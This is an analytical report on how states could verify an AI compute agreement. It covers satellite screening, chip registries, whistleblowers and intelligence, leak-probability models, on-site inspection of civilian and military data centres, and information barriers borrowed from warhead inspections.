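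Other sensors are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Instruments near a building can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibration from fans and compressors, and the vibration might reveal machinery underground. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that somebody has to place the instruments close to the suspected site first, and that damping could weaken the signal. Intercepted internet traffic is unlikely to help much, because the heaviest communication during training is between chips inside the data centre and never reaches an outside network.

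### The problem of false leads

Even an accurate search can produce mostly false leads, because hidden data centres are rare. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that could house one, and five of them do. A screening program that detects 90% of hidden data centres and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would, on average, flag four or five hidden data centres and about 1,000 other buildings.

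The search would find, on average, four or five of the five hidden sites. It would also flag about 1,000 buildings that are not hidden data centres, so fewer than one in 200 flagged buildings would be a hidden site. The list would have a 59% chance of including all five sites, but inspectors would not know which buildings they were, and few governments would let foreigners visit a thousand factories and hospitals to find out.

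A second test would shorten the list. If electricity records were as accurate as the images and the two sets of errors were unrelated, about ten false leads and four real sites would remain, which is a reasonable number of visits to negotiate. In practice, the errors would overlap. A large hospital has chillers on the roof, generators outside and a steady load at night, so both tests might flag it. If the second test kept 30% of the false leads instead of 1%, about 300 would remain.

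Concealment harms detection more than these averages suggest. If it reduced the detection rate from 90% to 20%, the first screening would find only one of the five sites on average, with a one-in-three chance of finding none, and would still produce the thousand false leads. Lowering the program's standards to catch more hidden sites would add thousands more false leads.

Inspectors need to do some of this work only once. After they have identified a building as a hospital, for example, they can concentrate in later years on buildings that have changed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which leaves time for many satellite passes. A host that converted an existing factory would give much less warning, so inspectors would still need to recheck buildings they had cleared.

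### Chips or buildings?

Given these difficulties, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should mainly track chips. Because distributed training can combine many small sites, they worry about clusters of 5,000 H100s, each of which needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Twenty such clusters would contain 100,000 chips without any building using more than 10 megawatts.

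Cooling probably would not reveal undeclared clusters, since some H100s can run on air cooling and a government could probably disguise the remaining differences. A state could also find enough power without much difficulty. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and hundreds of existing data centres already have enough power capacity.

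Their other main objection is that a search for data centres would turn up too many that aren't used for AI. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but a list of every site above 5 megawatts would still include many without AI chips, some of which run classified government networks. Satellite images alone would often not show whether a military data centre is full of AI chips or stores personnel records. Chip tracking would let the parties ask about fewer buildings, and it could start at the small number of factories that make the chips.

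This is a good case for making tracking the main control on new chips. Tracking does less for chips that were already missing when the agreement began, particularly smuggled ones, because no registry records where they are. Inspectors have to find those chips some other way, and satellites are among the few tools that work without the host state's help. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data-centre construction as well as chips.

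Searching also makes hidden chips harder to use. If satellites can find most large sites, a government with 100,000 secret chips has to spread them out. Scher and Thiergart suppose that splitting a training run across 20 sites might add 30% to its cost, which a government could easily afford. But it would have 20 sites to hide. If each had an independent 10% chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. At 1% each, the chance would be 18%.

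A state would use similar methods to hide all its undeclared data centres, so the chances of finding each one would probably not be independent. If the methods were good, inspectors might find none of the sites, but once they found one, they would know what to look for at the others.

Inspectors can use the ledger to estimate how many such sites to expect. Under the more optimistic assumptions about company records, they could detect a shortfall of about 260,000 H100-equivalents. If each draws one kilowatt, a state would need more than 26 sites to house them all while keeping every site below 10 megawatts. A stock of 5,000 would fit in one such site, which neither the ledger nor the satellites would be likely to reveal.

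## Insiders, interviews and intelligence services

Even if a data centre looks ordinary from above, the people who buy its chips, connect its power, keep its machines running and decide how to use them know what it is. Baker and colleagues think information from these people could be a way to verify an agreement in its own right, because large groups find it hard to keep a secret. This approach needs no new hardware, and Scher and Thiergart expect that governments could use spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews within a year.

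Hiding a site from satellites can require telling more people about it. Baker and colleagues point out that a government that wanted an underwater data centre might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them. They also expect underground or disguised sites to need more accomplices. Dividing 100,000 chips among 20 small buildings makes each building harder to see, but it also means that 20 sets of builders and technicians know something about the project.

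### Who would know

Baker and colleagues say the people who might know about undeclared chips include construction workers, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, finance and legal staff, researchers, and the officials who gave the orders. Their list doesn't give the number of people in each group, but there is some public evidence for researchers. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini.

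Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that training the most powerful systems of that year took about 10²⁵ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could do that much computation in a month. Its government would probably try to run the project with a smaller team than usual.

The table gives rough assumptions for a newly built site. The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and converting an existing building would take fewer builders.

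| People who know something (assumed) | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and electricians | 250 | 1,200 |
| Buyers, suppliers and administrators | 50 | 150 |
| Operators, maintenance staff and guards | 50 | 150 |
| Researchers and engineers | 100 | 400 |
| Officials and managers | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 2,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Perhaps ten people could run the 80 chips needed to break the strictest proposed training ban within a year. Human sources and satellites therefore both become less useful as the threshold quantity falls.

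Many of the people in the table would not know that they were helping to break an agreement. An electrician might know that a building has a 10-megawatt supply but not whether the government has declared the building.

Smugglers have sometimes talked quite freely. CNAS cites interviews in which Chinese chip sellers described labelling shipments as tea or toys. It also found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings from server sellers who stated their stock averaged about 1,200 chips. A secret government project may be harder to detect in these ways because, unlike a dealer, it doesn't have to attract customers.

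### Whistleblower programmes

A whistleblower programme gives employees a safe way to contact the inspecting state, their own state's compute declaration to compare with what they know, and some reason to take the risk. At best, an employee gives inspectors the address of a hidden site.

For an insider, the hardest part is probably making contact with the inspectors. Encrypted messages are little help if the insider's office has cameras or the host has tampered with their computer. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees visit an office near their workplace that the inspectors have secured. The host would have to send relevant employees there regularly, and every visit would last the same amount of time so that a long conversation would not reveal who had informed. Sending everyone would be impractical at companies like TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

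During the visit, employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. A technician who had installed chips at a site missing from the declaration would notice the omission. The two governments would agree in advance on what employees could disclose. They might allow an employee to report an undeclared building but not to hand over a copy of a model or its code.

The host chooses which employees to send to interviews, and would leave out those who work at a hidden site. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for omitted employees in publications and on social media, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. If the host sent impostors, one of them might report the deception. For undeclared sites, the most useful people to interview may be employees of chipmakers, construction firms and electrical suppliers. Inspectors already know these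 companies exist, and a hidden site has to buy from some of them.

Money might persuade some people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which Merrill Lynch paid $415 million and three whistleblowers received $83 million. Breaking an arms agreement produces no fine to share, so governments would have to fund the rewards themselves. Large rewards also encourage false accusations, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for claims that someone else can confirm.

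A determined government would tell as few people as possible, choose them for loyalty, and divide the work so that each knew only a small part. Baker and colleagues doubt that even generous incentives would overcome a major effort of this kind.

### Interviews

Interviews may reveal a violation even when nobody wants to report one. Inspectors ask employees an agreed set of questions and compare the answers with each other and with the declaration. They are more likely to find a contradiction than to hear someone admit a violation. If a site has declared 5,000 chips but its purchasing manager remembers ordering cables for 8,000, inspectors can ask for the cable invoices.

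A contradiction in an interview proves little by itself, because honest people misremember things too. The host state can also choose who is interviewed and rehearse their answers with them. Limiting the questions in advance protects trade and military secrets but makes rehearsal easier.

Although reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more powerful, Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them. The Plan A scenario assumes that better lie detectors will help rule out covert projects by 2040, but an agreement signed in the next few years would have to work without them.

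Inspectors might also keep track of the people a covert project would most want to recruit. In a post on covert projects from MIRI, the research group behind the draft by Scher and colleagues, the author guesses that AI algorithms would improve at about a third of their present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on them. Inspectors could regularly interview that many people and ask what had happened to anyone who disappeared from view. The author also proposes placing auditors inside AI companies, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at each power plant.

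This would not catch a project that ran copies of an existing model and needed no leading researchers. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, which will probably reduce how many people any project needs. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still have to build and maintain the data centres, and that others would still be in charge.

### Intelligence services

Intelligence services can gather information without the host's permission by recruiting informants (human intelligence), intercepting communications (signals intelligence) or breaking into computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that electronic spying could focus on AI developers, data centres and chip producers. Messages about purchases, building work and hiring are likely to reveal more than data traffic from training. The resulting reports are secret, are often based on fragments of information and may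 be wrong.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends first identifying the people and organisations most likely to break the rules. Intelligence services could then interview researchers and those close to them, and search financial records for hiring or chip rentals. The paper also proposes sting operations, in which officers pretend to recruit for a secret project or to seek chips for one. Stings might work well against smugglers, but they are less promising against a government project that picks its own staff and already has its chips.

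The same paper warns that AI research looks harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programmes. Chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips.

The host's counterintelligence service would vet the staff, watch them and keep sensitive records off outside networks. It could also plant false information. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, suggests that AI may help counterintelligence services predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate. The article still predicts that human sources will become more important, because AI will also spread disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure.

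Intelligence gathering would probably stay with national governments. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, and that an international agency that spied would expose states to new risks. Other countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has its own reasons to do it well.

### How likely is a leak?

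Suppose that n people know about a hidden site for t years, and that each has a chance p per year of giving the inspecting state usable information. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

With 2,000 people, three years and a yearly chance of 0.02% each, P is about 70%. The table shows how much depends on p.

| Yearly chance per person | 10 people, 3 years | 500 people, 3 years | 2,000 people, 3 years |
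|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 0.06% | 3% | 11% |
| 0.02% | 0.6% | 26% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 78% | more than 99% |

There is no good public estimate of p, the chance that any one person at a secret AI site provides a useful leak in a given year. Several things must go right for that to happen. In a hypothetical example, one person in ten understands enough to report something useful. One in 50 of these is willing to do so in a given year, and one in five of the willing finds a safe way to make contact. The inspecting state believes half of the reports. Multiplying the four chances gives a p of 0.02%.

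Private visits to inspectors might raise the chance of making contact from one in five to four in five. This would raise the chance of a leak over three years from 26% to 70% for the site with 500 people. But if the host divided the work so that only one person in a hundred understood enough, p would fall to 0.002% without the visits, and the chance of a leak would be about 11% even with them.

Leaks are also correlated, because the same security service watches everyone and the same loyalty or fear may keep them all quiet. Suppose the inspecting state thinks the host's security is equally likely to be excellent, with each person's yearly chance of leaking (p) at 0.002%, or ordinary, with p at 0.038%. The average is still 0.02%, but the chance of at least one leak among 2,000 people over three years falls from 70% to about 51%. With 10,000 people in the secret, it rises only to about 73%,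 whereas the simple formula, which treats leaks as independent, gives more than 99%. An inspecting state that used the simple formula would be too confident that silence meant there was nothing to find.

### Open and closed societies

Some researchers are fairly optimistic that an agreement could expose large covert projects. The MIRI post predicts that inspectors would find the vast majority of existing chips, with help from whistleblowers among other methods, and guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection. It describes political will as the main obstacle and predicts that leaders who feared superintelligence would accept very intrusive checks.

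The AI Futures Project has estimated how much computing power China could divert before American officials had unambiguous evidence, assuming that China began a year before an agreement and both governments acted competently. The estimate, as quoted by a reader under the group's July 2026 post *Additional research for Plan A*, is 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance that the project is found later. The post acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

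Both forecasts cover all the methods combined and rely heavily on judgement. Even if they are right, the undetected stock could be many times larger than 10,000 chips. The forecasts may also be too optimistic about informants. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret military site could go to prison or worse. The authorities might also punish the engineer's family, which would deter many people who are willing to risk their own safety.

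Baker and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers asylum as well as anonymity and rewards. Asylum would have to cover close relatives, and the whole family would have to leave before the security service noticed. A government could forbid the staff of a secret site, and their families, to travel abroad. A reward is useless to someone who cannot spend it without attracting attention. These protections would probably work better for people less closely involved in a project, such as a foreign supplier's employees or a former builder who has emigrated, but such people tend to know less.

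American secrets are easier to learn without an informant than Chinese ones. Chinese officials can read published permits, investigative reporting on large construction projects, and public statements by former AI company employees. American officials have fewer such sources in China. Private visits to inspectors would therefore give Washington more new information than Beijing, even if the rules were identical. Beijing might want something in return, such as better access to American company records.

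The difference is smaller for military sites. The United States also runs large classified programmes with carefully vetted staff, and an American who revealed one to Chinese inspectors could face prosecution for espionage. Both countries would have to change their laws to protect people who report only undeclared chips. Beijing would also have to sort through far more rumours than Washington would, many of them false, because so many people in the United States can publish what they like.

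### Acting on a secret report

Suppose an informant tells American officials that a hall under a particular factory is full of undeclared chips. If the officials publish the report, Chinese investigators will look for whoever knew, and a detail such as a delivery date could narrow 500 suspects to a handful. If the officials leave the details out, China can say the accusation was invented, and other governments will struggle to judge who is right.

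Officials can instead use the report to decide where to look for evidence they can show openly. They might order new satellite images of the factory, check deliveries of electrical equipment to it, and then ask for a visit based on what they find. Scher and colleagues similarly combine intelligence work and whistleblowers with challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites the host has not declared. But gathering open evidence takes time, and the host might move the chips before inspectors arrive.

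Inspectors could help protect an informant by asking to see several sites at once. If they visited ten factories and had a secret report about only one, the host could not easily tell which request the report had prompted. But this would use up nine visits that inspectors might need elsewhere. They would also have to avoid making a request just after an employee's visit, because the timing might reveal who had talked.

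The host also has reason to be suspicious, since a rival could invent an informant to get into a military site. One solution is to allow each side a few challenge inspections a year without requiring an explanation, so that the inspecting state doesn't have to reveal its source. The limit would discourage states from using inspections for ordinary spying.

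## Inspecting data centres, including military ones

Satellites, registries and informants can lead inspectors to a building, but the inspectors then have to go in and count the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. Their comparison doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, so many of the practical rules have to come from older arms treaties.

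### A routine visit

No rival governments are known to have inspected each other's AI data centres. Scher and Thiergart outline a simple method in which the host keeps a registry of its chips and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample is present. Ordinary auditing practice can supply most of the details.

Before the visit, the inspectors receive a list of each chip's type, serial number, server and rack. Once they name the site, the host has to stop moving equipment, or it could replace missing chips with others from elsewhere. Serial numbers give some further protection, because a borrowed chip's number would not match the list.

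On arrival, the inspectors compare the building with its floor plan. They measure the outside, add up the sizes of the rooms and ask about any space left over. They also follow the main power cables and cooling pipes, since a room full of AI chips needs both.

The next step is a random draw, which neither side should control. Each side can write down a secret number, and a program that both have examined can use the sum to pick servers from the list. The host then can't prepare the right racks in advance, and the inspectors can't use the draw to open a rack that interests them for other reasons.

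A technician employed by the host shuts down each chosen server, slides it out and opens it. The inspectors compare the printed serial numbers, and where possible the chips' electronic identities, with the registry. If a chip is missing, the host has to produce a repair record and the chip itself.

Before leaving, the inspectors put numbered seals on the servers they have checked, so that on their next visit they can see which ones have been opened. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and controls at the exits if visits were too rare to catch chips being moved.

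Repairs break seals, and if 5% of the chips at a site with 100,000 failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day. An inspector could live nearby and watch the repairs, or the host could store the failed chips in a sealed room until the next visit.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect inspectors to check a data centre fully at the start, then return for random checks, repairs and challenge inspections. They consider it infeasible to inspect every chip in detail frequently, because there are already millions of them.

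### What a sample can prove

The formula for the chance of finding at least one false entry in a declaration, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, also works for missing chips, where f is the share missing and n is the number checked. If 1% are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

The formula assumes that draws are independent, but AI chips usually come in servers of eight, and a host would probably remove whole servers. If inspectors checked their 300 chips by going through every chip in 38 servers, their chance of finding a gap would fall to 32%. To get back to 95%, they would have to check about 300 different servers, but only one chip in each.

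If each server took ten minutes to open and check, four teams could check 300 in about 12 hours. They would need 65 eight-hour days to check all 12,500 servers at a site with 100,000 chips.

At a site that large, 1% is 1,000 chips. An agreement with a very low threshold quantity might require inspectors to detect the loss of 80 chips, or ten servers. They would have to check about 3,200 servers, a quarter of the site, for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

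None of this shows that the list is complete. If a host with 100,000 chips lists 90,000 and puts the rest in an undeclared building, f is zero, and inspectors will find everything in order even if they check all 90,000.

Inspectors can test whether a building's chip list is complete by picking positions from the floor plan and checking whether the hardware there is on the list. This can reveal unlisted chips at a declared site, but not undeclared sites elsewhere.

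The chance of finding false entries also depends on the number of visits. If a country had 200 declared sites and all the false entries were at one of them, 18 random visits would have a 9% chance of including that site, however many servers the inspectors opened. Inspectors should probably visit the largest sites most often and choose some of the small ones at random.

### Lists and visits under New START

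New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, is probably the best model for combining lists with inspections. Under the treaty, each country allowed the other 18 visits a year.

The two governments exchanged data twice a year on their missiles, launchers and bombers. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each side notified the other when one moved or changed status. They had sent more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

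Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice but named the base only after landing. At a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide the design.

An agreement on chips could copy most of New START's inspection rules, including letting inspectors name the site shortly before they visit. But New START did not let inspectors search suspicious sites that had not been declared. Each government relied on its satellites to notice undeclared missile silos or submarines, which are much harder to hide than a hall of computers. An AI agreement would therefore also need challenge inspections of suspicious sites.

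The treaty also shows how easily access can end. Visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the exchange of data broke down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

A similar break in inspections would damage a chip registry more. Missiles stay in service for decades, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that new chips could make up a large share of the world's computing power in a little over a year. After three years without visits, inspectors might not have seen most of the machines on the list.

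### Military data centres

The hardest site to inspect is a classified data centre run by the armed forces or an intelligence service. A visit would show the rival where it is, which could help in planning a missile strike or a cyberattack. The number of chips would suggest how heavily the armed forces relied on AI. Inspectors would see which power lines and generators an attacker had to disable, and network cables might show which other bases used the site. Labels on equipment would identify suppliers, whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit or sabotage. The surroundings might also reveal the site's purpose, for example if it stood next to a satellite ground station.

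Governments may want to leave military sites out of the agreement. But the host state decides which sites count as military. It could move chips from a civilian data centre to an army base, or hand the whole data centre to the army, and inspectors would then have no right to inspect the chips.

Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist today, but they warn this may change as governments recognise what advanced AI could do for them. Exempting military data centres from inspection would let governments build such facilities lawfully.

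Exempting military data centres might also hide the most dangerous chips from inspectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that computing power may be more closely related to certain risks in military AI than in AI generally, and calls for a shared system to monitor its military use. The paper treats this link as a hypothesis that needs more research. Even so, a rival would struggle to accept an agreement that covered data centres used by banks and universities but not those used by the army.

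Commercial cloud companies make it even harder to separate military data centres from civilian ones. In December 2022 the US Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Some classified work runs in separate, closed facilities, but less sensitive military work can share a building with civilian work, and the same chip could run both on the same day.

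A count of holdings doesn't depend on who is using the chips, so inspectors can count everything in a shared hall without asking about customers. Only closed military facilities need special rules. The agreement should define those facilities by something visible, such as a separate building on a list fixed in advance. Otherwise one military customer could be enough to exempt a whole commercial data centre.

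### Managed access and covers

Managed access means letting inspectors in under rules that protect unrelated secrets. The most detailed model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. During a challenge inspection, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

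Most of these rules suit a data centre. The host could turn off screens, cover the labels on network equipment and lead inspectors along a fixed route. It could also bring them in a windowless vehicle. They would still know roughly where they had been, however, and the rival could then use satellites to locate the site.

Shrouding, or covering equipment, is harder to use with chips than with warheads. Under New START, inspectors could still count a covered warhead as one object, but a covered computer cabinet might contain 32 H100s or none.

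Inspectors could ask the host to uncover a few cabinets of their choice, just far enough to show whether there were AI chips inside. Suppose a hall has 400 covered cabinets and 20 of them hide a total of 640 chips. Checking ten cabinets would give inspectors about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and they would have to check more than 50 to reach 95%. A host that wanted to protect real secrets might refuse that many, so the two sides would have to agree on the number before the inspection.

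### Counting without entering the hall

Inspectors could stay outside a data centre and count what goes through the gate. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Both groups examined vehicles large enough to carry the banned missiles.

A gate count shows only changes in the stock, so somebody still has to establish the starting number of chips. Chips are also much smaller than missiles. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, but one person can carry a single chip in a rucksack. Removing ten chips a day would add up to 3,650 a year. To prevent this, guards would have to search everyone's bags, and foreign inspectors watching the searches would learn who worked at the site.

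A site's electricity use limits how many chips it can be running. If a base draws 12 megawatts and other equipment uses 7, the remaining 5 could run about 5,000 H100s at one kilowatt each. An error of 1 megawatt in the estimate for other equipment would change the result by 1,000 chips.

A separate meter for the computer hall would reduce that error, but it would miss chips that are switched off or powered by their own generator. Baker and colleagues also list unsolved technical problems with such sensors, including how to manufacture devices that both sides can trust.

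The meter could reveal secrets if it were too precise. Harack and colleagues note that a thousand power readings a second from a single chip can leak data about what it is processing, but they consider such a leak infeasible with combined figures. A daily total for the whole hall would probably be safe, and it would be enough for a rough check on the count.

The same report proposes a way for inspectors to count military chips without learning where they are. Inspectors from both sides would examine a small data centre built into a shipping container and seal it. The host state could then take it anywhere, while devices inside kept sending signals to show that nobody had opened it. If the signals stopped for too long, the host would have to bring the container back.

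The report calls this idea highly speculative. The signals might reveal the location, and every repair would require another inspection. Repairs may be less of a problem for an agreement that only counts chips, because the host could leave failed chips in place. If 5% failed each year, a container with 100 chips would still have about 86 working after three years. The most serious weakness is that a military unit may have to stop transmitting during a crisis, just when the rival would be most alarmed to lose contact.

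### A military allotment

The parties could instead let each side keep a fixed number of chips at military sites that nobody inspects. Harack and colleagues suggest limiting such exemptions at first and tightening them over time. They point out that others could infer something about how much computing power goes to the military from the size of the exemptions.

Whether an allotment is tolerable depends on the threshold quantity. The covert project in the Plan A scenario had 0.25% of the world's chips, which would have been about 50,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An allotment of 20,000 H100-equivalents would be well below that. But 800 chips could reach a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP within a year, so the allotment alone would be 25 times too large under that limit.

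The parties also need a way to enforce a cap, because a closed hall with 40,000 chips may look much like one with 20,000 from outside. They could limit the hall's power supply to 20 megawatts, but if computing performance per watt keeps rising by a factor of 1.6 a year, the same supply could run about 80,000 H100-equivalents after three years. To keep the cap at 20,000, they would have to lower the limit to about 5 megawatts by then.

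The registry offers a better check on newly made chips. Each side could record which chips it sends to its armed forces and subtract them from the allotment when they leave the factory. This wouldn't reveal undeclared chips that the armed forces already had.

Cryptography could ease the separate problem of secret locations. A government can list its military sites and give its rival a digital fingerprint of each entry. The rival can't work out the entry from the fingerprint, but it can tell later if anyone has changed it. Harack and colleagues describe this as an escrow, from which a government reveals parts of the list over time or when challenged.

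Suppose there are 40 entries and the inspecting state may open four a year. If five are false, it has a 43% chance of opening at least one of them in the first year, while the other 36 entries stay secret. The escrow also helps the inspecting state check that the list is complete. If satellite images show what looks like a military data centre, the inspecting state can ask the host to open the entry for that site, and the host can't add one after the challenge.

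States could also move most military chips from bases to sites that foreigners may visit. Soldiers would use the chips through encrypted connections. Commanders would dislike relying on links that an enemy could cut and on buildings whose location the enemy knew. Harack and colleagues suggest a compromise in which states develop AI at large, known sites but run finished models in hidden containers. A state that broke the agreement would put its development sites at risk of attack, but its rival would be less able to disarm it with a first strike.

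Finally, the parties could send inspectors from a third country or an international agency, who would report only whether the count was correct. The host would reveal less to its rival, but the rival could not examine the evidence itself. Each government would also worry that the other had recruited some of the inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest that a neutral body could begin the work and the rivals could take over once they were used to it. That seems sensible for civilian sites, but a government that refuses its rival access to an intelligence centre today may still refuse in ten years.

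### Challenge inspections

These arrangements cover sites that the host has declared. For other places, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the agency that enforces the ban, carry it out. The host cannot refuse, and the agency's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

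The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Within 12 hours of their landing, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing and let them inside within 108. The inspection can last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

These limits may give a host too much time to remove its chips. A host that used all its time could delay entry until five days after the notice. Chemical weapons can leave traces that inspectors detect in samples long afterwards, but removed servers leave only empty racks, thick power cables and cooling equipment. An empty hall with a 10-megawatt supply would be suspicious, but it would not prove that AI chips had been there. The parties would need to monitor the exits almost from the moment of the request, by satellite if nobody could reach the site in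 time.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. A government that requests one may have to reveal what it knows, will look foolish if the team finds nothing, and can expect a request in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody has tested the timetable on a host that is trying to hide something.

A yearly quota of visits that need no justification, as suggested in the previous section, might work better. The visits would be routine, so requesting one would not amount to a public accusation. Visits under New START had this advantage, and the United States and Russia carried out more than 300 of them.

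### Are data centres easier to inspect than weapons?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. For weapons that contain AI, they expect only limited verification even after those five years. Almost any detail of a weapon's design might help an enemy defeat it, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors have gone. An inspector walking through a data centre, by contrast, sees mainly the layout, machines and cables they came to inspect.

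An agreement about holdings requires less verification than is described in the report, because inspectors only need to confirm that the chips are there. According to the report, hosts already have well-established ways to show what equipment a building contains. Inspectors could therefore start counting chips long before anyone can verify computations.

The comparison with past inspections is less secure. The report cites the 1987 missile treaty as evidence that states will admit inspectors to very sensitive places. But that treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, so the hosts were showing weapons they were about to destroy, whereas a military data centre would stay in use. New START is a closer parallel because it covered weapons in service. Its inspections worked for nine years, but each side already knew where the other's missile bases were.

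The main secrets of a military data centre are its location and surroundings, which inspectors would learn even without seeing a screen. The report therefore recommends that governments keep AI hardware away from weapons and other sensitive equipment. In 2025, however, the US Air Force invited companies to propose AI data centres on unused land at several of its bases, and every such project makes later inspections harder to negotiate.

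Data centres also can't be sharply distinguished from weapons. A warship might carry a container with 100 AI chips, and a hundred such ships would carry 10,000. The parties could count these chips against the military allotment when they left the factory, without ever inspecting the ships. The report's distinction is convincing for large halls in separate buildings, where most of the computing power is likely to be, but doesn't settle what to do about small clusters in the field.

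### A visit to Varn

At Varn, an invented air base, the host government has declared a computer hall with 4,000 H100s in 500 servers and 125 cabinets. Another 75 cabinets, which the host has covered, are supposed to contain storage and communications equipment. The agreement gives inspectors 24 hours in the hall and lets them have 15 of the covered cabinets opened.

Six inspectors land in the capital and name Varn as the site they will inspect. The host stops all movement of equipment and starts recording vehicles at the gate. The next day, a bus with covered windows takes the team to the hall.

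The building's outside measurements don't match the floor plan. A locked room of about 100 square metres lies behind one wall, and the host says it contains encryption machines. The host will not open the door, but it shows the inspectors the room's only power cable, which can carry 20 kilowatts. That is enough to run only about 20 H100s, so the inspectors accept the explanation.

The inspectors draw 150 of the 500 servers, and two teams check them in about 12 hours. If the host had removed ten servers, containing 80 chips, the inspectors would have a 97% chance of noticing. They find two servers missing. The host produces one from a repair room, with the right serial numbers, and says the other went back to its manufacturer. The registry has no record of that transfer, so the server's eight chips remain unaccounted for.

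The covered cabinets are harder to judge. The inspectors choose 15 of the 75, and none contains an AI chip. If ten cabinets had been full, with 32 chips each, the inspectors would have had a 91% chance of finding at least one of them. With three full cabinets, or 96 chips, the chance would have been about even.

The hall's meter shows an average of 4.6 megawatts. The declared chips should use about 4, and the host says the other equipment uses 0.5. The remaining 0.1 could come from measurement error or from about 100 extra H100s. If all 75 covered cabinets had been full and running, the reading would have been more than 2 megawatts higher.

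On the way out, an inspector asks about a hangar where satellite images show new cooling units. The host replies that the hangar is outside the declared hall and that the visit is over. To get inside, the inspecting state would have to use one of its three challenge inspections for the year.

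## What each side must trust, and what inspection gives away

The inspectors at Varn relied on the hall's power meter. They needed to know that it was accurate, and the host needed to know that it contained no hidden recorder or transmitter. Every instrument used in an agreement has to satisfy both sides. The inspectors may suspect that a meter built by the host reads low, and the host may suspect that a meter brought by the inspectors is a spying device.

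### Lessons from warhead inspections

Nuclear researchers faced this problem long before anyone proposed counting AI chips. An inspector watching a country dismantle a warhead wants proof that the warhead contains plutonium, but exact measurements could reveal military secrets.

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to develop an information barrier, an instrument that measures an object, keeps the readings secret, and shows only whether the object passes an agreed test. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a version in which a radiation detector sends its readings to an electronic unit. A green light means the declared material is present, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the readings.

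An inspector who thinks the host has rigged the instrument can't trust its green light, so the two countries designed the instrument together and each built one. They used ordinary commercial parts in removable modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module, then examine the one removed. Afterwards, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

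Inspectors can guard against tampering by choosing at random among identical copies of an instrument. Suppose the host supplies ten and has tampered with one. The inspectors pick one to use and take the other nine apart. They have a 10% chance of using the bad copy and a 90% chance of finding it. If the host tampers with two or more, at least one is always among the nine. The instrument they used stays with the host, so it cannot carry secrets out.

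This works only if inspectors can recognise tampering, which is a good reason to keep the instrument simple. The British and Norwegian engineers wrote their software in two programming languages to learn which version was easier to check.

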